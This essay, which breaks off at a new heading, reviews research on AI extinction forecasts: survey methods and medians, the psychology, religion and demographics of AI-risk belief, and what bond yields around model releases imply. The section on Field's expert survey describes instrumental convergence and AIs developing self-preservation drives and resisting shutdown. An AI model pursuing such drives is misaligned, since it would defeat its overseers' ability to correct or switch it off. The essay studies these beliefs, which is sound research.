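In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that forecasts of extinction rest on no special knowledge. In a related argument in 2024, they had argued that someone who forecasts extinction from AI has neither a record of similar cases nor a tested theory. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion.

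Some evidence supports them. Bouchard cites a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute that asked about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

Such results are a good reason not to base a law on the difference between a 3% and a 6% risk. They don't show that the risk is close to zero, since that claim is also a forecast made without a record of similar cases. A forecaster's good record on nearer questions, such as how quickly AI improves at programming, may be little evidence that she can judge the risk of extinction, because that also depends on how machines and governments would behave in circumstances nobody has seen.

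### Ten people's p(doom)

Even when each answer is sincere, the number that makes the headlines depends on how someone summarises them. Suppose ten people give these answers for their p(doom):

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 30%, 90%

The ten answers add up to 150, so the mean is 15%. The median is 4%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are 3% and 5%. Eight of the ten people gave answers below the mean. If the most worried person lowers her answer from 90% to 50%, the mean drops to 11% and the median stays at 4%.

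The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean can be more useful to someone who needs one number to act on and has no idea which of the ten respondents is right, because it includes the 90% answer with a one-in-ten chance of being correct. Readers can't tell from either figure that the group includes both a person who sees no danger and one who expects disaster.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the survey of 2,778 AI researchers all reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% figure was the median, so half of the researchers answered 5% or more.

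The 23% that LEAP published for rapid progress in 2025 was a mean, while the 20% that Karger and colleagues quote for LEAP's experts in February 2026 was a median, so the difference is no evidence that experts had become more sceptical. The two measures can differ even within one group. In Karger and colleagues' own survey, the economists' mean for the same scenario was 14% and their median was 10%.

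### Where AI is outpacing the forecasts

At least one of the panels' shorter-term forecasts already looks too cautious, although it is too early to check their forecasts for 2050. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In spring 2026 LEAP asked how long a task the best AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

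Governments may also be moving faster than the panel expected. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the suspension as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

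Even if experts come to expect faster progress, their economic forecasts may hardly change. The median economist in LEAP's February 2026 wave gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the chance given by the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues. Both expected annual growth of 2.5% until 2030.

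## Who expects catastrophe and who expects continuity

People who follow the same news about AI can come away with opposite expectations. Researchers have tried to explain the difference by personality, religion, expert knowledge, age and nationality. Almost everything they have found is a correlation between a trait and an opinion, which doesn't show whether the trait led to the opinion, the opinion led to the trait, or something else led to both.

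### Personality, and ten minutes with a chatbot

In June 2023, within a month of the Statement on AI Risk, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults from Prolific for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world".

In *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, "p(doom)" is a score for agreeing with such statements, not a probability. Someone who gives a takeover a 5% chance and rarely thinks about it could honestly disagree that he worries. That may be why the participants seem so much calmer than respondents to the AIMS survey from the same months, 47.9% of whom agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction. The mean score was also only slightly below neutral, at 3.4 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, according to a summary of the paper by the AI consultancy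 OwnYourAI.

Participants with better social skills, higher self-esteem, a more agreeable personality or a greater liking for technology tended to have a more favourable view of AI's large-scale effects. Lonelier people, and people who scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low moods), tended to have a less favourable view. These are correlations, so the reasons are uncertain. Anxious people may expect the worst of most things, including AI. Losing a job could also make someone both lonely and suspicious of software that does office work.

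One part of the study could show cause and effect, because Guingrich and Graziano randomly chose some participants to talk to a chatbot (ChatGPT, Replika or Anima) for at least ten minutes before the survey. According to OwnYourAI, the conversation made no significant difference to their attitudes, except that it made them less interested in talking to another chatbot. Slovic's work on unfamiliar hazards suggests that fear of a technology should fade as people get used to it. Ten minutes is too short to test this properly, and many participants had probably tried a chatbot already.

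Hedrih's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* brought the study to a wider audience in March 2026, when the answers were almost three years old. Guingrich and Graziano had said that their conclusion applied "at this moment in time", so it is evidence about the first summer after ChatGPT, not about 2026.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

Some people already have beliefs about how the world will end, and AI may or may not fit into them. Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied these beliefs in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026). After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 Americans in mid-2025, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

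Nearly one in three Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet told DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia, and others the destruction of the planet by something like a comet. The figure therefore doesn't show that a third of Americans hold the catastrophe view of AI.

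The researchers measured these beliefs on five dimensions. They then randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five types of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these measures included spending 10% of the country's economic output on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

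| Dimension | What it measures | What it correlated with |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Seeing the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme measures |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Seeing the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme measures |
| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Less support for extreme measures |
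| Personal control | How much influence the person feels they have over it | More tolerance of risk, and more support for extreme measures |
| Emotional tone | Whether the end will ultimately be good or bad | Among those who thought it good, more tolerance of risk and more support for extreme measures |

Random assignment made the five groups similar, so the researchers could compare types of risk fairly. But they couldn't randomly assign beliefs about the apocalypse, so the links in the table are still correlations. The links are also only partly about AI, because about 280 people (a fifth of 1,409) would have read about technological risk, which covered disinformation as well as AI.

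The last row puzzled the researchers because it shows that people who think the end will be good also support drastic steps to prevent it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. It may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with every survey statement, which would lead the same person to welcome the end, tolerate the risk and support martial law to prevent it. People who look forward to a new order may also be willing to overthrow the existing one.

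End-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, which is a lot for a psychological questionnaire but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divinely caused end, yet most people in every group, religious or not, thought humans would play a part. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reported earlier experiments with mixed results. In two of them, firm believers in an immortal soul resisted an article predicting humanity's end less than other people did. In three others, thinking about symbolic forms of immortality made believers resist such predictions more.

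### Do experts worry because they know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people who work on AI or study it, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew eight technical concepts, four of them from AI safety.

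One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a chess system and a drug-design system will both do better if nobody switches them off. Another was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

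*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes these clusters as "two polarized camps", which goes too far. The clusters consist of correlated statements, and many experts agreed with statements from both. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

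Experts who were less familiar with safety concepts tended to be less concerned. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which means each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

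Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats this as established, citing his survey as evidence that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to safety ideas than others. But people's views on AI risk could easily affect whether they read the research in the first place. A doctoral student who is already worried about AI has more reason than an untroubled colleague to read about how it might go wrong, and will soon come across ideas such as instrumental convergence.

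Career and views on AI are most clearly linked among the safety researchers in the sample, since people who worry about AI are more likely to choose that career and then learn its vocabulary at work. Most of these researchers came from a single fellowship, which also funded the survey.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
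| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The published percentages and averages are consistent with a group of only seven or eight safety researchers. They knew the concepts well and rarely thought the risks were overstated, so they could account for much of the correlation. Recalculating it without them would show how much they contribute.

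Field also ran a small experiment, randomly assigning participants to read one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article on AI that didn't mention human extinction. If experts are calm mainly because they haven't encountered the arguments, the warnings should have made participants more concerned. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea, because only 87 people continued past the reading (about 22 per text) and reading an essay for five minutes teaches far less than studying a field. A better test would be to teach safety concepts to a random half of a machine-learning class and survey everyone a year later.

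The most concerned experts were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could therefore argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. That argument rests on the same kind of evidence as the claim that people dismiss the danger because they haven't studied it.

### Age, sex and party

In a Russian online poll of 1,800 adults from 3 to 6 November 2026, older people were more likely to think that fears of AI escaping human control are justified. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda, 49% of people aged 18 to 29 thought so, 55% of those aged 30 to 44, 62% of those aged 45 to 59 and 68% of those over 60. Even if only 300 respondents were under 30, the margin of error for that group would be about 6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups. But a person can think a fear is justified without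 expecting it to come true. The poll also can't show whether age itself causes the gap or something related to age does, such as using AI less.

The age pattern was reversed in Billet's American study, where younger people tended to hold stronger beliefs about the end of the world, except among evangelicals and Muslims. So young people aren't necessarily calmer about the future in general, and may just have other dangers in mind.

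The poll also can't be compared with an earlier Russian one, because the two measured different things. www1.ru's *I'll be back* (2025) reported in July that nearly a third of Russians feared a "rise of the machines". In November 2026, 59% called fears about control justified. Many people who find "rise of the machines" silly would accept that a worry about losing control is reasonable, so the higher figure doesn't show that fear had nearly doubled.

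*Attitudes towards AI* (2024) summarised several earlier studies in which women, older people, ethnic minorities and people with less education were more often concerned about AI. These correlations are with concern about AI in general, including its effects on jobs and privacy, and may not hold for concern about extinction. The education result doesn't necessarily conflict with Field's, in which people who knew more tended to worry more, because a degree in a subject such as law or chemistry doesn't teach AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence.

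The best recent American evidence on party differences is about regulation. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that in 2025, 41% of Americans thought federal AI regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. The first group was larger in all 50 states, including heavily Republican and heavily Democratic ones, so wanting stricter rules can't be confined to one party. There could still be a sizeable gap between the parties within each state, and wanting regulation isn't the same as fearing extinction. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine European and English-speaking countries and concludes that opinion on AI divides more by geography than by ideology.

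### Work, use and country

In the largest recent comparison between countries, Bruschi and colleagues (2026) studied how far about 64,000 people in 32 countries saw AI as a threat to their work or as a help with it. According to Klement's summary of the results in *AI – friend or foe?*, people in finance and professional services were more likely than factory workers to see AI as a threat. People in healthcare, construction and IT were more likely to see it as a help.

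Klement explains the optimism by saying that ChatGPT can't build a wall, which makes sense for builders but not for IT workers, since AI can write code. IT workers may be more optimistic because they already use AI and know where it fails, or because people who like new technology go into IT.

People in less productive economies, such as India, China and Brazil, tended to see AI as a help, while people in Western Europe and Canada were more sceptical. The difference probably predates chatbots, since Americans already expressed worry far more often than Indians did in the eight-country survey of 2019. People who trusted their government were also more likely to see AI as a help. Klement thinks this is because they expect the state to protect them, but the reason may equally be that they trust institutions in general, including the companies that build AI.

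None of this shows which countries expect catastrophe, because a nurse in São Paulo can welcome software that writes up her notes and still think a later system might kill everyone.

The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries. On average, a third saw generative AI as an opportunity for their job, a third as a threat and a third as both. The social divides were much the same in each country.

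People who use AI tend to be more hopeful about it, but they also chose to use it. In December 2025 Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its language model Claude in 159 countries, and overall they saw more advantages than disadvantages. Kirchner points out in *AI Use* that the survey left out everyone who doesn't use AI, including people who avoid it because they fear or dislike it. Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot session was much smaller, but it is better evidence of how using AI affects opinion, because people were assigned to it at random.

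### Is "doomer" a group identity?

Critics call people who expect catastrophe "doomers", and people who want AI developed as fast as possible are called "accelerationists". Field cites both words as examples of name-calling in an online debate that he thinks is becoming tribal.

"Doomer" and similar terms appear mostly in the writing of people who disagree with the view these words describe. Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI "doomer" narrative is all wrong* is a typical headline. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, the writer asks why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers" and points to incentives for doomsaying. According to Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'*, the computer scientist Cal Newport coined the newer term "doom trolling" for AI companies that solemnly describe the harm their models will do while acting as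 if they can't prevent it.

*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* reports a study of 543 people that measured "AI pessimism aversion", the tendency to see AI's benefits and neglect its dangers. People who scored higher on it tended to feel more in control of their own lives. Scores also overlapped heavily with answers to simple questions about liking or disliking AI, so the new term may add little beyond the assumption that optimists are overlooking something.

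An insult becomes a group identity only if the people it describes start to think of themselves as a group. Researchers could begin by asking them whether they do. *Longtermism Beliefs* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's distant future should be a high priority. It introduces a questionnaire whose scores distinguish people who call themselves longtermists from people who don't.

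Adopting a label doesn't show loyalty to a group, since plenty of people call themselves early risers without feeling loyal to other early risers. Loyalty would show in how people treat each other. For example, researchers could give participants $10 to divide between two strangers, one who shares their view of AI and one who doesn't. They could also ask participants to rate the same argument about AI safety, randomly attributed to a well-known doomer or a well-known accelerationist. If the ratings depended heavily on the name, participants would be judging the side more than the argument, although some of the effect could come from trust in the person's expertise.

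The correlations in Field's survey are weak evidence that experts divide into tribes, because the beliefs also support each other logically. Anyone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own has a good reason to think that people can switch it off, whatever their friends believe. Some of his other results are evidence against such tribes. Experts' views on whether AIs might deserve moral consideration had little to do with their other answers, and people in industry were at least as firm as safety researchers in rejecting the claim that safety work wastes time.

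The general public seems even less divided into two camps. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common, and that the same people often felt both.

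## 2023 to 2026: financial markets and beliefs about AI

Some economists have searched market prices for signs of what investors expect from AI, because investors who misjudge the next thirty years can lose a lot of money, while survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong. These economists have mostly looked at government bonds. A bond pays fixed sums on fixed dates, so news about AI affects its price mainly by changing how much people want money on those dates. By contrast, the price of an AI company's shares also depends on the company's profits, its competitors and the law.

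### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. It shows how much extra people want later in return for not spending their money now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that this rate should rise sharply if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

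A teacher who expects to be much richer next year will lend $100 for a year only at a high interest rate, because the money will matter less to her then than it does today. If she thinks she may be dead next year, she also has less reason to wait. The same expectations make people want to borrow more. With fewer people willing to lend and more demand for loans, the interest rate rises until there are enough lenders.

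Economists write the simplest version of this as

r = ρ + g / σ

where r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The letter ρ (rho) stands for impatience, the return that people would want even if they expected to get no richer, and a yearly risk of extinction adds to it. The letter σ (sigma) measures how readily people shift their spending from one year to another.

Chow and his colleagues illustrate the formula with σ = 1, impatience of 1% and per-person growth of 1%. This gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to the rates in rich countries at the time. They define the good version of transformative AI as technology that raises world growth above 30% a year. With growth of 30%, the formula gives an interest rate of 31%.

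### A 2% chance of extinction every year

Suppose people come to believe that AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone in each coming year, and still expect growth of 1% for as long as humanity survives. The risk raises ρ from 1% to about 3%, so the real interest rate rises from 2% to about 4%.

A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $1,000 in 30 years is worth $552 today at a real interest rate of 2% (1,000 / 1.02³⁰) and $308 at 4%, which is 44% less. That drop is close to the chance that nobody will be alive to collect the money, because the probability of surviving 30 years with a 2% annual risk of extinction is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

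Most people report a much smaller risk than this. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 0.05% a year, which would raise the interest rate by 0.05 percentage points. The median American in Rethink Priorities' poll gave extinction a 15% chance by 2100, or about 0.2% a year. If all Americans saved and borrowed as that answer implies, the real interest rate would rise from 2% to 2.2%. Rates often move that much for unrelated reasons, so low rates are not evidence that people who give such answers are insincere.

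### What low interest rates rule out

In an earlier forum post, *AGI and the EMH*, the same three economists pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They suggested that investors may be right that transformative AI is unlikely within that time, or may be badly underestimating how soon it will come. The puzzle was still open in March 2026, when Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), about why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

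Low interest rates are good evidence that investors as a group don't expect 30% growth or a large yearly risk of extinction, but much weaker evidence about how capable they expect AI to become. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth of 2.0% if AI progress is slow and 3.3% if it is rapid. With σ = 1, that difference raises the interest rate by only 1.3 percentage points, so an investor could expect AI to outperform people at most work and still lend at a fairly ordinary rate.

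Growth might also fail to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there are different kinds of economic growth. Chow and colleagues give two cases where the kind matters. If AI invents valuable new products, such as a drug that adds twenty healthy years, an extra dollar may be worth as much to people after they get richer as it was before. And if people care only about how their income compares with their neighbours', growth that raises everyone's income equally doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. In both cases the risk of extinction would still raise interest rates.

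Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people save more when they don't know what is coming. In one standard version of the formula with σ = 1, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in expected growth lowers the interest rate by half a point. A standard deviation of 20 points lowers it by two points, enough to cancel the effect of the 2% yearly risk of extinction.

Fear of a disaster that people would survive can lower interest rates, because someone who thinks AI may ruin the economy without killing her has good reason to hold bonds that will still pay when she is poor. Fear of extinction pushes rates in the opposite direction, although a survey might count both fears as the catastrophe view.

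The link between ordinary growth and interest rates has some support. Chow and colleagues compared growth forecasts with real interest rates across a large group of countries, using inflation-protected bonds where they existed and inflation forecasts elsewhere. Real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected more growth. But these were differences of a few percentage points, and growth of 30% a year would be far outside the range of the data.

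### Bond yields around new AI models

Interest rates depend on so many things that other influences could easily hide AI's effect. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate that effect by studying the releases of 18 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They measured how the yield on American government bonds, the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price, changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it.

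Yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average across the 15 release dates in the researchers' main chart. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, but for a bond that makes one payment in 30 years, a fall of this size raises the price by about 3.5%. To test whether chance could explain the fall, the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. For bonds of ten years or more, only about 2% to 3% of chance results would be as extreme.

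The yields moved by no more than usual around the releases, but they moved downwards more consistently. This surprised the researchers, who had expected large moves in both directions because, if new models bring important news, some should be better than investors had hoped and others worse.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a larger version of the study published in July 2026, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. It leaves out DeepSeek and also uses a longer window of 30 trading days, about six weeks, on either side of each release. Yields again fell, by more than 10 basis points for some bonds.

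This time the researchers also sorted the releases by how the forecast date for general AI on the website Metaculus moved around the time of each one. The date moved closer for 17 releases ("faster" releases) and further away for the other 13 ("slower" releases). The table shows the probability of getting changes at least as large as those observed if the releases had no effect on yields. These probabilities account for the number of kinds of bonds the researchers tested.

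| Releases | Three weeks either side | Six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| The 17 "faster" ones | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| The 13 "slower" ones | 0.976 | 0.744 |

At the usual 5% level, the result for all releases is statistically significant in the shorter window but not in the longer one. The result for "faster" releases is significant in both. A stricter method, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, gives weaker results, with p-values in the shorter window of 0.080 for all releases and 0.030 for the "faster" ones.

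A further test used the size of each change in the forecast, not just its direction. In the shorter window, yields on longer-term bonds tended to fall more when the forecast date moved closer by a larger amount. In the longer window, this relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

### Few releases and plenty of other news

Thirty release dates is a small sample, and many of them are close together. Sixteen were in 2025, so most trading days that year fell within three weeks of at least one release, leaving few other days for comparison. Andrews and Farboodi handle the overlap by adding up the effects of neighbouring releases, which works properly only if each release has about the same effect.

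Other news moved bonds in the same weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The researchers found that no single date accounts for the result. Yields on long-term bonds still fell around "faster" releases after they adjusted for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. When they left out two or three dates at a time, yields still fell, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

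The timing is also a little hard to explain, because yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, when most investors can't have tried the model. Leaks could be the reason, since outside testers often get early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But leaks could explain the whole pattern only if news regularly reached bond traders two or three weeks early.

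### What a fall in yields could mean

Taken at face value, the fall is the opposite of what the theory predicts when investors become more convinced of explosive growth or extinction. In the simplest model, it means investors came to expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. In the 2026 version, the average release would correspond to a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

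*Pricing Transformative AI*, by Andrews and Farboodi, shows that bond prices can't separate two extreme outcomes of AI, which the paper calls "doom" and "bliss". A bond is worthless both to someone who is dead and to someone who already has everything she could want.

They could, however, test whether changing expectations of doom or bliss explained the whole fall. Suppose an ordinary bond costs $300 and an inflation-protected bond with the same payment date costs $500. If the chance that anyone will need the money drops by a tenth, the prices fall to $270 and $450, and the first bond still costs 60% as much as the second. But in the 2026 data this ratio changed around releases, at least for longer-term bonds. Something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

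The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The economist Daniel Björkegren calculated that the 2023 and 2024 releases in the original study would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. If changing beliefs about doom or bliss were the only cause, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of one or the other would have had to fall by 3 percentage points. It would therefore have started at 3% or more a year, which comes to at least about 60% over 30 years. Hardly any surveys suggest that people in 2023 thought doom or bliss was that likely.

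Other economists have proposed explanations in which investors needn't have become gloomier about growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe three of them:

- Good news about AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer, and so save more.
- The gains may go to rich households, which save much of their income and put some of it into safe assets.
- AI may improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer.

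The price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts slightly against the last explanation. But that insurance covered only five years, and the largest doubts about the government's debt are about the years after that.

None of the three explains why yields fell after encouraging releases but didn't rise after disappointing ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "disappointing" releases weren't bad news overall. After these releases, forecasters moved one predicted date later, but on other questions, such as whether AI would reach human level before 2040, they still became more optimistic about progress on average.

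### Open models and the opposite result

Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning people can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), Björkegren repeated the analysis with 23 open and 24 closed models from late 2022 to 2025, including open ones from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

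From 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points for releases of closed models, much as in the original study, but rose by 11 to 15 basis points for open ones. Across all 47 models, the effect was small and hard to tell from zero.

The rise is less certain than the fall. In some of his checks, yields around open releases were hard to distinguish from their usual trend, while the gap between open and closed releases was more stable. He also divided the models by performance, distance behind the best model of the day, effect on the Metaculus forecast, and, for open models, whether they came from China. None of these divisions consistently explained the changes in yields.

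This makes it harder to believe that investors were reacting to what AI can do. Open and closed models use much the same technology, and forecasts of general AI shifted in similar ways around both. Björkegren suggests that borrowing may explain the difference. If any company can adapt an open model, many more companies may want to borrow to build their own systems, which would push interest rates up. Investors might also think that open models make doom or bliss more likely, or the release dates may have coincided with other events.

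His results also conflict with part of Andrews and Farboodi's newer study, because he found no clear difference between releases that brought the forecast date closer and those that pushed it back. Andrews and Farboodi found that difference in a sample of only closed models, so it may not hold for AI in general. But they report similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. More releases should help to settle this. Until then, there is suggestive evidence that investors react to AI news, but only weak evidence about which future they expect.

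### Betting on the end of the world

Markets usually correct mistakes because somebody can profit from them. If wheat is too cheap when a drought is coming, traders buy it now and sell it after the harvest fails. A trader who thinks that other people underestimate the risk of extinction can't profit in the same way, because if extinction happens, nobody will be alive to pay her or to spend the money.

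*AGI and the EMH* advises people who think the market is wrong to borrow cheaply now or bet that interest rates will rise. She could still do either, but the bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time. Suppose she bets against the bond that costs $552. If everyone shares her fear five years later, when the bond has 25 years left, its price will be about $375 and she will make a large profit. If everyone else stays calm until the final week, she will never profit from the bet, even though she was right.

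Borrowing avoids this problem because she can spend the money right away. But banks want proof of income and regular repayments. Even with a 2% risk of extinction every year, humanity is more likely than not to survive the next 30 years, in which case she would still owe the bank.

Some people object that fear of extinction wouldn't lead anyone to save less. People who fear it may plan for the future in which they survive, because their choices make no difference otherwise. But the theory only requires that savers give a little less weight to years they may never see, and Chow and colleagues cite earlier research that links the risk of death to how much people save. The risk of extinction should have a stronger effect than an ordinary risk of death, because extinction would also kill the children for whom many people save.

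The lack of a payoff still weakens the evidence from low interest rates. A few well-informed traders can move a price when correcting a mistake is profitable, but otherwise the price depends much more on what ordinary savers, pension funds and insurers believe. If most of them have never thought seriously about extinction from AI, interest rates will be low whether or not the danger is real.

### AI shares as insurance against AI

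A person can insure herself more easily against an AI that takes her job than against one that kills her. Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that this may be one reason why AI shares are so expensive. Andrew Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents generated everything after the preface from his outline. In the preface, he lists several of their errors and one of his own, a flaw in the outline that the agents missed and that made one proposition wrong. The basic idea doesn't depend on that proposition.

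The model describes a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 75% of what it did before (1.5 × 0.5). Most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares the household can't buy. It can buy shares in listed AI companies, whose dividends grow to 3.2 times their former size, while other companies' dividends grow to 1.2 times theirs.

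AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs money, so it will accept a high price for them, much as people buy fire insurance even though they expect to lose money on it. With a 1% yearly chance of such a leap, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends.

The possibility of extinction reduces this premium, because investors can't collect on the insurance if they are dead. If investors come to think that half of these leaps would kill everyone, they should be willing to pay less for the insurance, since it pays out in only half of the cases.

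In the model, high prices for AI shares are consistent with fear of AI, but ordinary hopes of profit could also explain today's prices. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca assumes that households that are richer when transformative AI arrives will get a larger share of its labour. Competition to build wealth before then could raise one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%.

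These models and objections give different predictions for bonds and shares:

| What investors come to expect | Real interest rates | AI share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast growth that benefits most people | Up | Unclear, because profits rise but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today |
| Human extinction | Up | Down |
| AI that enriches its owners and displaces other people | Down in some models, up in others | Up |
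| A disaster that leaves survivors poor | Down | Depends on which companies survive |

### Rising shares as a sign of confidence

Most people never look at the yield on a 30-year bond, but they do hear when AI shares rise or crash. Such news could affect how dangerous they think AI is.

For instance, an office worker who is uneasy about AI may see the enormous sums invested in it and conclude that people who know more than he does aren't worried, even if the investors are. This would resemble the smoke-filled room experiment, with share prices in place of calm faces. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI kills everyone can still buy shares to profit if it doesn't, and in Chen's model, fear of displacement makes the shares expensive.

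Share prices were also a poor guide to how investors reacted to new AI models. Andrews and Farboodi applied their method to the S&P 500 and to shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. When new models were released, both mostly moved as they would have around randomly chosen dates, even when bond yields fell.

A survey experiment could test whether people draw this conclusion anyway. Researchers could show participants a true chart of AI shares from a good month or a bad one, then ask how likely a catastrophe is and how worried they think investors are. The results would support the explanation if the chart changed both answers, and if it changed estimates of catastrophe mainly among people whose view of investors had also changed.

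### Owning shares

People who own AI shares have a reason to hope that warnings about AI are wrong, because strict regulation could cost them money. The affect heuristic might also lead them to judge a company's products as safer because they feel good about the company that made them richer.

A simple comparison of shareholders with everyone else couldn't establish either effect. Optimists are more likely to buy AI shares, so shareholders could be calmer even if owning shares changed nobody's mind. Some worried people may also buy them, such as an illustrator who buys Nvidia shares because she expects AI to take her work. With enough buyers like her, a survey could find little difference between owners and non-owners even if ownership made people calmer.

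Researchers could get around this by randomly giving half their participants $100 in an AI fund and the other half $100 in a fund without AI companies, then asking both groups about AI risk some months later. People who own AI shares only through a pension fund would make a useful comparison, because many of them don't know what the fund holds, so owning the shares can't make them calmer about AI.

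### Warnings as marketing

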